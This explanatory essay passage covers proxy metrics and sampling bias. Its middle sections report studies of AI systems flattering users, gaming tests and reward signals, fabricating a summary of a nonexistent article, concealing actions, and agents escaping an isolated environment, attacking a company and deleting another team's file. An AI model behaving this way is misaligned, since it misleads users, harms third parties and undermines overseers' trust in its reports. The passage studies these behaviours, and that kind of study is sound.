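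Real cases often involve both. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (Harris and Tayler, 2019) discusses Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked them by how many products each customer held. Employees under pressure to raise that number opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The employees almost certainly didn't think customers wanted these accounts. If anyone had lost sight of the strategy, it was probably the managers who kept pressing for more.

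In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how people with rich and subtle values can enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of those values, and come to reason with that version instead. For example, someone takes up exercise for their health and ends up caring about their step count. Nguyen also draws on research into American law school rankings. Before the rankings, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, many assumed they wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

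Nguyen thinks people adopt numbers as goals because numbers are clear and easy to defend to others. People who do this stop adjusting their values in light of experience. Institutions usually design metrics to compare many people quickly, so those metrics are unlikely to fit any one person's life well.

One might object that people often adopt a crude target on purpose, and that a step counter helps some of them get out of the house. Nguyen's work on games suggests that the difference is whether the goal has an end. A player who cares only about winning can drop that goal when the game is over, but grades and citation counts have no such end. Nguyen argues from examples, which show how capture can happen but not how common it is. Capture also makes the failure harder to identify, because people whose values have changed are getting what they now want. They have gone wrong only by the standard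 of what they used to value, or would value on reflection.

### A program that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. It gave each patient a risk score and automatically put forward those in the top 3%. The developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

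Cost is a plausible proxy for need because sick people use more care. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. As a result, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the program put forward. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. Changing the training target had a smaller but still large effect. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the researchers trained a predictor on cost, and 26.7% Black when they trained one on the number of active chronic conditions.

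The program did not take race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Its social bias came from the target, which did not include need, so the error was made by the people who chose that target. Like surrogating managers, they may have let a convenient number stand in for a harder question. When the researchers worked with the developer on a target that combined predictions of health and cost, a measure of the bias fell by 84%.

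### How approval rewards flattery

Developers of chatbots face a similar choice of target. Nobody can automatically check whether an answer is helpful, so in post-training they often rely on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its scores as the reward. A common method assumes that raters will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

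1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score.

Suppose raters with a mistaken belief compare two answers, a wrong one that agrees with them and a correct one that does not, and choose the wrong one 60% of the time. The reward model will fit these choices if it scores the wrong answer about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4). A language model that only maximizes this score will give the wrong answer every time, rather than 60% of the time. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

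Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed a large set of raters' choices and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

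Training models on approval can also reward answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became no more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, note similar behaviour in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

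A model that flatters users may still be able to give the correct answer. Some of the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested answered a question correctly, then apologised and changed the answer when the user expressed doubt. This pattern would be expected if training had rewarded agreement. The raters are more likely than the model to be mistaken about which answer is correct, because a rater who prefers a pleasing wrong answer usually thinks it is the better one.

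### Reasoning models and badly written tasks

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Much recent work is on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before answering. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wants.

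In one setting, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter, but there aren't enough valid sales, so it can meet its quota only by logging an invalid one. In another, it has to complete a set of written tasks, but one task file is empty and the scoring program checks only that every answer is present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. In a third, a customer-service model is supposed to share a link where customers can rate it. The researchers measured how much more often the model left out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones.

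Every leading model tested gamed its goals at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models from Anthropic did so least often. A comparison of four pairs of models was more informative than the ranking. Each pair consisted of a model and a version of it that had undergone further reinforcement learning. The further training raised the rate of gaming in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with the training having included many coding problems.

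This resembles the finding from Chicago, where teachers also cheated more when rewards depended more heavily on the score. However, a teacher anticipates a reward, while a model's weights change because of past ones. The models also became more capable with training, and some earlier versions had made too little progress on the harder tasks to cheat at all. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded cheating or only encouraged a style of reasoning that leads to it.

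They also tried two remedies. Telling models they could skip tasks they couldn't solve brought the rate in the empty-file setting below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. This suggests that many of the invented answers came from misreading what the user would accept. This remedy worked less well in the coding settings, where one of the tests required a wrong output. Forbidding the specific trick reduced the behaviour in most models but did not eliminate it, and developers often won't know which trick to forbid.

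### Games with a hidden answer

It can be hard to tell whether a model has cheated. Most researchers read through what it did or ask another model to judge, and both methods are error-prone. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by planting opportunities to cheat. A model plays a text game such as Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, and has access to a set of files. One file contains the answer, and the software records whether the model opens it. In other games, the source code has an exploitable bug, or a file reveals or alters the instructions given to an opponent.

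Across 21 games, 12 models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs, each consisting of three games. The models' averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The most common method was exploiting a bug (34.8%), and the least common was tampering with the opponent's instructions (3.8%). A model's rate for one method did not predict its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but altered them in only 5.7%.

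Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five models:

- **Difficulty.** They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle and added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack between pegs. Most models cheated more as the game became harder.
- **Instructions.** Telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, though never to zero. Threatening to replace a model that lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini in fact cheated less under pressure.
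- **Memory.** Some models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but after using it once they nearly always used it again.

The researchers call the last pattern "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that a model that has found the file no longer needs to search for it. They also take the repetition, along with written reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, as evidence that the cheating is deliberate. Repetition is evidence against an accident, but it is weaker evidence that the model regards the act as forbidden, because the standard instructions set out the rules of the game without mentioning the files. The effect of instructions is better evidence, because a model that opens the file after an explicit ban can't have misunderstood in the same way as one that nobody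 warned.

### Whether the model knows what people want

Çağatan and Zhao withheld the goal from language models playing text versions of "gridworlds", small maps originally designed for safety research. The model receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designer intended. In one map, the agent is meant to race around a track and earns observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto one arrow and back again, which earned reward without finishing a lap. Its average hidden reward was 12.66, compared with 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without being told to.

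A related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.06. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96. They conclude that the task's wording is not the main cause of the failure, since the instructed model still trailed the other model, which had received no goal. But the instruction closed a little over half the gap, so not knowing the goal seems to have been a large part of this model's problem.

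Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. In another map, a tile may switch the agent off, and the designers don't want the agent to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

The researchers then trained smaller models on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both rewards, with no such gap between them. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion adjustable weights earned an observed reward of about 22 in the boat race and a hidden reward near zero. They had found the back-and-forth trick early, and training strengthened it before they had tried a full lap. As with Smaldino and McElreath's simulated scientists, selection by the measure was enough to produce behavior that exploited it.

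The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which set limits on which systems a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When staff asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead.

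*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports similar evidence from groups of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). Across 17 experiments, Vaid told 20,111 agents that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. They may have reasonably inferred that the organisers allowed it, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, apparently because seeing it had taught them the method.

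### Cheating rates in December 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are no longer the newest. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models, including several released in November. Its reward-hacking test gives each model 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a news report on it, Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

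| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Small differences in the table mean little because the uncertainty is considerable. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, and Google's models alone span most of it. Capable models therefore don't inevitably cheat often. AISI similarly concludes from its own tests that the details of training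 matter a great deal.

### How well the tests represent ordinary use

Most of these tests give the model a reason or an opportunity to cheat. Some tasks are impossible to complete honestly, which may be rare in ordinary work, and some leave it unclear what the rules allow. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

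*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems available up to mid-2025. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The reviewers rated the evidence on reward hacking, which came from two of the studies, as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Later work has addressed some of the reviewers' concerns. For example, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method of planted opportunities to realistic programming tasks.

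Rates also depend heavily on the task, so no single percentage can be a model's general rate of cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit research institute, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming test. Gray Swan's scenarios are closer to everyday work than Wordle is, but the company chose them and also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data, and Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself.

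AI agents also cheat outside planted scenarios. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, causing real damage, while about 1,200 agents exchanged messages about ways to deceive the scoring program. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something.

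Evidence of AI agents behaving this way in everyday use comes mostly from complaints. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy. Nobody has verified these reports, and people post about failures far more readily than about jobs that went well. Users are also unlikely to report flattery they enjoyed or a faked result they never noticed. Jacob and Levitt could estimate how common cheating was because they had answer sheets from a whole city, including those from honest classes. A similar estimate for AI agents would require a random sample of ordinary jobs, checked by people who knew what each user had wanted.

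## Learning from small or skewed samples

Public complaints about AI agents are a poor sample of how the agents behave, and people learn much of what they know from similar samples. They can't observe a risk or a stranger's honesty directly, so they estimate it from the cases they happen to have seen, read about or remembered. If those cases are few or skewed, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the reasoning is sound.

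### Sound reasoning from poor samples

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of samples!* (2000) that many apparent errors of reasoning come from the samples people reason about. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, divide judgement into two stages. The environment supplies a sample, and the mind then processes it. If the sample is biased, the judgement will be biased too, even when the mind processes the sample without bias.

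People tend to think murder is more common than suicide, which is false in the United States, and they underestimate deaths from heart disease. Tversky and Kahneman attributed such errors to "availability", the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But newspapers report far more murders than suicides, so, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, readers who remembered every reported death equally well would still overestimate murder.

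Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic measured this imbalance in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), comparing two American newspapers with official statistics. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murder, yet the papers carried about three times as many articles about murders as about diseases. This fits the sampling account but does not prove it, because editors may choose stories that readers already find striking, in which case people's interests could explain both the coverage and the misjudgement.

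Experimenters can separate the two stages by recording what each person saw. In one study that Fiedler and colleagues describe, participants judged how likeable somebody was from a few randomly drawn character traits. Their judgements closely followed the traits they had drawn, even when chance made the draw unusually good or bad. However, negative and uncommon traits counted for more than others, so participants were not simply averaging the sample.

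Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed a more precise version of the account in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). They propose that people describe their sample accurately but assume that the population has the same properties. This assumption causes little error for some properties, such as the average, but for others it produces errors whose size one can calculate in advance.

### Why small samples make people overconfident

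The spread of a small sample is a misleading guide to the spread of the population. Suppose someone makes n independent observations from a population with variance σ² and computes their variance around their own average x̄. The result will itself average

E[(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²] = ((n − 1)/n) σ²

The variance of five observations, measured around their own average, is on average 80% of the true variance. It is too low because that average is calculated from the observations themselves, so it lies closer to them than the true average does. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying by 5/4. Someone who makes no correction will tend to think the world is less variable than it is.

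Programs make the same error when they overfit. A very simple program might predict that every new case will equal the average of its five training cases. If the cases have variance σ², the program's squared error averages 0.8σ² on the training cases and 1.2σ² on new ones, which is 50% higher. The error on new cases combines the variance of the cases themselves, σ², with the variance of the program's estimate of the average, σ²/5. Engineers detect the difference by testing a program on cases they kept out of its training.

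A similar calculation applies when people give a range that they are certain contains some unknown number. Suppose a person recalls five comparable values and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. A sixth value from the same population is equally likely to take any of the six places in the order, and it falls outside the range if it is the lowest or the highest, so the range will be wrong a third of the time. With three remembered values, it will be wrong half the time.

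Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) tested this idea with the populations of countries in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. To estimate Burma's population, someone might recall a few other Asian countries and use their populations as a guide. In the paper's simulation, ranges based on three countries contained the true figure about half the time, as the argument above predicts. When real people give ranges they call 100% certain, about 40% of those ranges typically contain the true figure.

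The account also predicts that the same limited memory will make people severely overconfident when they construct a range, but only very slightly overconfident when they assess someone else's. Suppose a second person sees a finished range and has to say how likely it is to be right. If that person recalls their own set of three countries, on average about half will fall inside the range, so they will answer "about 50%", which is correct.

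Hansson and colleagues had 20 students construct ranges and another 20 assess them. The assessors were less overconfident, but they still overestimated their accuracy by about ten percentage points, where the model predicted almost no error. They became more overconfident when they later constructed ranges themselves. Hansson and colleagues suggest that people may recall many of the same countries in both samples, which would make the second sample less independent of the first. If so, the remedy has the same weakness as a machine-learning test whose cases are too similar to the training cases.

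### Rare events that never appear

Small samples also tend to miss rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1, someone who makes five independent observations has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of never seeing it. The observed frequency is still correct on average across people, because those who do see the event see it in at least 20% of their observations. But most people never see it, and if they trust their sample, they will conclude that it does not happen.

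A more cautious observer might start by assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After seeing an event k times in n observations, the best estimate of its probability is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). Five observations without the event give 1/7, or about 14%, instead of zero. But when the true probability is 10%, such observers' estimates from five observations average about 21%, because they began by assuming that the event was as likely to be common as rare. Correcting well for a small sample therefore requires some knowledge beyond the sample.

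Psychologists study these effects by offering people two boxes that pay out money. Some participants read the odds, while others sample from each box as often as they like before making one choice that counts. The table gives results from a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, which Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig reprint in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*.

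| Risky option | Safe option | Chose risk after reading the odds | Chose risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, the people who sampled behaved as though the rarer outcome mattered less. For example, they were twice as willing to risk a 10% chance of losing 32.

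Wulff and colleagues combined data from more than 6,000 participants. When one option was safe and the other risky, people typically drew only 14 samples in total from the two. Someone who drew seven from each would have a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Across all the problems in which people decided when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome 36% of the time.

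Participants' choices mostly made sense given what they had seen. Those who had missed an outcome chose the option with the better observed average 89% of the time, and those who had seen every outcome did so 66% of the time. People who read the odds instead chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. The difference is partly because small samples exaggerate the gap between two options, which makes the choice easier. That may also be why people stop sampling so early.

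Small samples explain much of the neglect of rare events in these experiments, but not all of it. They were the largest cause that Wulff and colleagues found. But in 3,681 trials, the frequencies a participant had seen nearly matched the true odds, and sampling still led to different choices than reading the odds did.

Outside the laboratory, even long experience can be a small sample. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, consider a vaccine that causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations for an even chance of seeing one such seizure, and 23,024 for a 99% chance. The same arithmetic applies to a program that learns from medical records. A random sample of n cases has an even chance of missing any event whose probability is about 0.69/n. For a million records, that is an event that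 occurs in about seven of every ten million cases. A larger sample would be likely to include rarer events, but it could still miss some.

### How average error hides a minority

A large sample can still mislead if it contains the wrong mix of cases. Training usually minimizes the average error over the training distribution. Suppose a diagnostic program is wrong for 5% of patients in group A and 30% of patients in group B. If group B makes up a share p of the cases, the average error is

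(1 − p) × 5% + p × 30%

When B is 5% of the cases, the average error is 6.25%, which may look acceptable. At a hospital where half the patients belong to B, the same program's average error will be 17.5%. The program is as accurate for each group as before, and the average rises only because the mix of patients has changed.

The average error also affects what the program learns. With 95% of the cases in A, cutting the error on A by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points, while the same improvement on B lowers it by 0.05 points. If the program cannot improve on both groups, training will reduce the error on A by one point even if that adds up to 19 points to the error on B. Testing on withheld cases will not reveal the problem if those cases come from the same mix and the engineers look only at the average.

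Engineers can count each error on B 19 times, which gives the two groups equal influence. This helps if training has sacrificed accuracy on B to improve accuracy on A. It helps less if the data include too few patients from B, because the extra weight adds no information about other patients in B. It may also make the program fit chance patterns in those few cases more closely. Collecting more cases from B addresses both problems.

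### Unfamiliar faces

Face recognition shows how a skewed sample affects both humans and machines. In *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (2001), Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined results from nearly 5,000 participants. People were about 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and about 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for a familiar one if it was of another race.

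The networks discussed earlier learned from faces that researchers had chosen, but commercial developers seldom disclose their training data. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues therefore compared programs by where their developers worked. They combined eight programs from Western countries into one program and five from East Asia into another. When they set the programs to make very few false matches, as most security systems require, each combined program was more accurate on faces from its own region.

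Across the full range of settings, however, Phillips and colleagues found that both combinations were more accurate on white faces, and the gap was much larger for the Western one. White and East Asian people who judged the same pictures showed the usual other-race effect, but their accuracy varied less with the race of the face than the programs' did. A developer's location is only a rough guide to its training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effects of experience than studies of networks that researchers trained themselves.

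A face-recognition program gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and counts them as a match when the score passes a threshold. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) tested four programs and found that all of them needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for white faces to produce the same rate of false matches. A system with one threshold for everybody would therefore wrongly match East Asian strangers more often than white strangers. The study also found that the measured bias depended on which pairs the testers included, so a program can look fairer on one test than on another.

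Something similar may happen in people. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity from East Asian and white participants as they looked at faces. The researchers found it harder to tell from the recordings which face a participant was seeing when the face was of another race. They linked this to the brain representing such faces as more alike. A program that gives two strangers a high similarity score also fails to separate them, but this does not show that brains and networks make the error in the same way.

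Adults are generally worse at recognising children's faces than other adults' faces, but Guy and colleagues cite a study in which teachers who worked with children showed no such difference. Their own networks, trained only on adult faces, were also worse at recognising infants' faces than adults'. On their scale, where guessing scores 0.5, the gap grew from 0.016 with fewer than ten training pictures to 0.191 with ten thousand or more. The networks improved on infants' faces too, but much more slowly.

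Guy and colleagues also cite evidence that people gain little from merely seeing faces of another age group, but improve when they have to tell the individuals apart. The number of faces someone has passed in the street may therefore be a poor measure of their relevant experience. The networks had to identify the person in every training picture, so they never merely saw a face.

### Skin disease on dark and light skin

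Doctors and diagnostic programs both learn about skin disease from collections of photographs that have often included few pictures of dark skin. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed 364 pictures of 46 diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Each doctor could suggest several diagnoses. Dermatologists were right 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

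The researchers then gave the doctors suggestions from a program designed to perform equally well across skin tones. Accuracy rose by more than a third in both groups of doctors, but among the primary-care doctors the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin grew. The program's design did not make the doctors' decisions equally accurate across skin tones, because they still had to judge when to accept its advice.

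In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested leading AI programs and dermatologists on a more varied set of pictures. Both did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training the programs on these pictures closed their gap between skin tones, which is good evidence that their earlier training caused the error.

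The evidence about the doctors is weaker, because nobody changed their training in the same way. Some signs of disease, such as redness, may also be harder to see on dark skin, which would make diagnosis harder for even the most experienced doctor. Dermatologists often supply the labels from which programs learn, so a program could copy their mistakes as well as make others because of gaps in its collection of pictures.

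### Investors and the markets they have lived through

Investors can look up more than a century of share prices but have lived through only part of that history. In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to test whether people give extra weight to returns from their own lifetimes. They compared people of different generations in the same year, allowing for age, income and other differences between households.

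People who had lived through lower stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them. Recent returns had the strongest influence, particularly on the young. The stronger effect on the young is roughly what one would expect if people treat their lives as a sample, because one bad year is a tenth of a ten-year sample but only a fiftieth of a fifty-year one.

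The study also found that people with worse experiences were more pessimistic about future returns, which supports a belief-based explanation. But living through a crash can also make people more fearful without changing what they expect, which the sampling account does not predict. The survey results may reflect both pessimism and fear. A program trained only on prices from a bad decade would make similarly pessimistic forecasts, but it would not feel fear.

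### Whether warnings, more data or better-balanced data help

People sometimes allow for the limits of a sample. In two experiments reported in *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022), people's choices depended on how much statistical confidence a sample justified. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* found that people can report what they have seen very accurately if they draw the whole distribution on a screen and a computer calculates the range from it. This fits the idea that people often know their sample well but draw the wrong conclusions from it.

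Skewed samples seem harder to correct for than small ones. Fiedler argued in 2000 that people lack the ability to understand and correct for how a sample came about. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes experiments in which participants heard some arguments more often than others. The repetition swayed them even when it was obvious, and sometimes even after a warning. This may be because people who are warned learn that their sample is skewed, but not what a fair one would contain.

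More data helps people in some tasks. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants who could draw 20 values from a skewed distribution estimated its average better than those who could draw ten. But people may not use everything they have learned. In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004) taught 26 people the incomes of 136 fictional companies and gave half the people twice as much practice. The extra practice improved their individual estimates, but they were just as overconfident as the others when they gave ranges. A model in which people recalled about five companies at a time fitted both groups best.

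This was a small experiment, and the model failed to predict a difference in the width of the two groups' ranges. Four later experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) also suggest that people build a small sample from memory to answer a question. Participants sometimes guessed values that they correctly identified as the least likely when asked directly. If this account is right, short-term memory often limits how many past cases can affect a person's answer. A trained network has no such limit, because every training case can adjust its weights. More data from the right mix of cases should therefore reduce small-sample errors more reliably in networks than in people.

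More data from a skewed mix can increase the gap between groups, as it did for Guy and colleagues' networks. Changing the mix has worked better. Balanced training removed the other-race effect in Tian and colleagues' networks, and Guy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akbari and Dobs in which mixed training substantially reduced it. An engineer can also train a new network on a better set of pictures at any time, whereas for people, contact with other races apparently has to come in childhood.

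Rebalancing a sample requires knowing which cases are missing. Researchers already thought to check race and skin tone, but a sample may also lack cases that nobody has thought to look for. These gaps are especially hard to notice when the learner's own choices kept the cases out.

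## Learners whose choices decide what they see

People go back to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they ate badly. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) explains that this habit is usually sensible, but that it corrects impressions that are too favorable and not those that are too unfavorable. A diner who has an unusually good meal at a mediocre restaurant will return, and later meals will correct the impression. But if the diner has a bad meal at a good restaurant, they will go on thinking it is bad because they won't return.

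Jerker Denrell and James March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that once a cat has jumped on a hot stove, it will never jump on a hot one again, but it will not jump on a cold one either (retold in Fujikawa, 2009, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). The cause is adaptive sampling, in which a learner tries an option more or less often depending on how good it has seemed so far.

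### Why bad first impressions last

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that trying an option less often after poor results is enough to bias a learner's beliefs about it, even if the learner never avoids it completely. For example, a firm whose first recruits from one university did poorly might then hire from there only when it cannot fill its places from elsewhere.

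In Denrell's model, a learner takes k draws from an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the average of these draws is above a cut-off c, the learner takes h more draws, and otherwise l more. The learner then averages all the draws. The expected result is

−[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

This is negative whenever h is larger than l. Suppose σ = 1 and c = 0, and the learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is not. The formula gives −0.141, although the option's true mean is 0.

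The same number can be worked out in steps. After two draws, half of all learners have a positive average, with a mean of 0.564, and half have a negative one, with a mean of −0.564. Learners with a positive average take ten more draws. The expected value of each new draw is zero, and the first two are only 2 of the 12, so the expected final average is 0.094. Learners with a negative average take one more draw, so the first two are 2 of the 3 and the expected final average is −0.376. The two groups are the same size, so the expected average across all learners is the midpoint, −0.141.

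Denrell reports that 58.7% of these learners finish with a negative average, and an exact calculation gives 58.5%. About 37% of those who start well finish with a negative average, but only 20% of those who start badly finish with a positive one.

The result does not depend on the normal distribution. If n is the number of later draws, then

expected final average = true mean + Cov(first average, k/(k + n))

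where k/(k + n) is the weight that the first draws carry in the final average, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. If a good start leads to more draws, high first averages get low weights, so the covariance is negative. A learner who looks harder at options that start badly, such as a hygiene inspector who keeps returning to kitchens that failed, will err in the other direction. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more (−0.705 in the example if σ = 5), and it shrinks towards zero if the learner keeps sampling.

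### Rational learners who end up pessimistic

The learner in this example gives an average of three draws as much weight as an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner, who starts from the known range of options and revises each belief in proportion to the evidence, would give the average of three less weight. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are right on average, but that most of them still end up with a low opinion of what they tried.

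A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose half of a city's restaurants are good, and 100 diners each try a different one. The first meal is good 80% of the time at a good restaurant and 20% of the time at a bad one. Fifty diners have a good first meal and keep going back until they know whether their restaurant is good, which 40 are and 10 are not. The other 50 have a bad first meal and never return. They put the chance that their restaurant is good at 20%, which is correct, since 10 of those 50 restaurants are good. The average belief across all 100 diners is 50%, which matches the share of restaurants that are good. But 60 diners think their restaurant is more likely bad than good (the 50 who never returned and the 10 who found out it was bad), although only 50 restaurants are bad.

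The average estimate among rational learners cannot drift, because a rational learner who expected new evidence to lower an estimate would have lowered it already. Pessimists outnumber optimists, but they hold their views less firmly. In Denrell's simulations, which used the same plan of two draws followed by ten or one, 53.4% of Bayesian learners ended with estimates below the true average for options of that kind. With noisier payoffs, the share was 57.7%. A survey that only counted opinions would therefore find too many critics even if everyone surveyed had reasoned perfectly.

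### Trust and risk

Deciding whether to trust strangers produces one-sided feedback, because people who lend money to a dishonest person find out, while people who refuse an honest one never learn of their mistake. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed people short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Participants greatly underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy. Those who learned how every stranger had behaved, including the ones they had turned down, became less cynical.

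Fujikawa asked 42 students in Kyoto to choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students chose the riskier but better button only 48% of the time, and three pressed it just once. In the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues described earlier, 88% of people took the same gamble after sampling for free.

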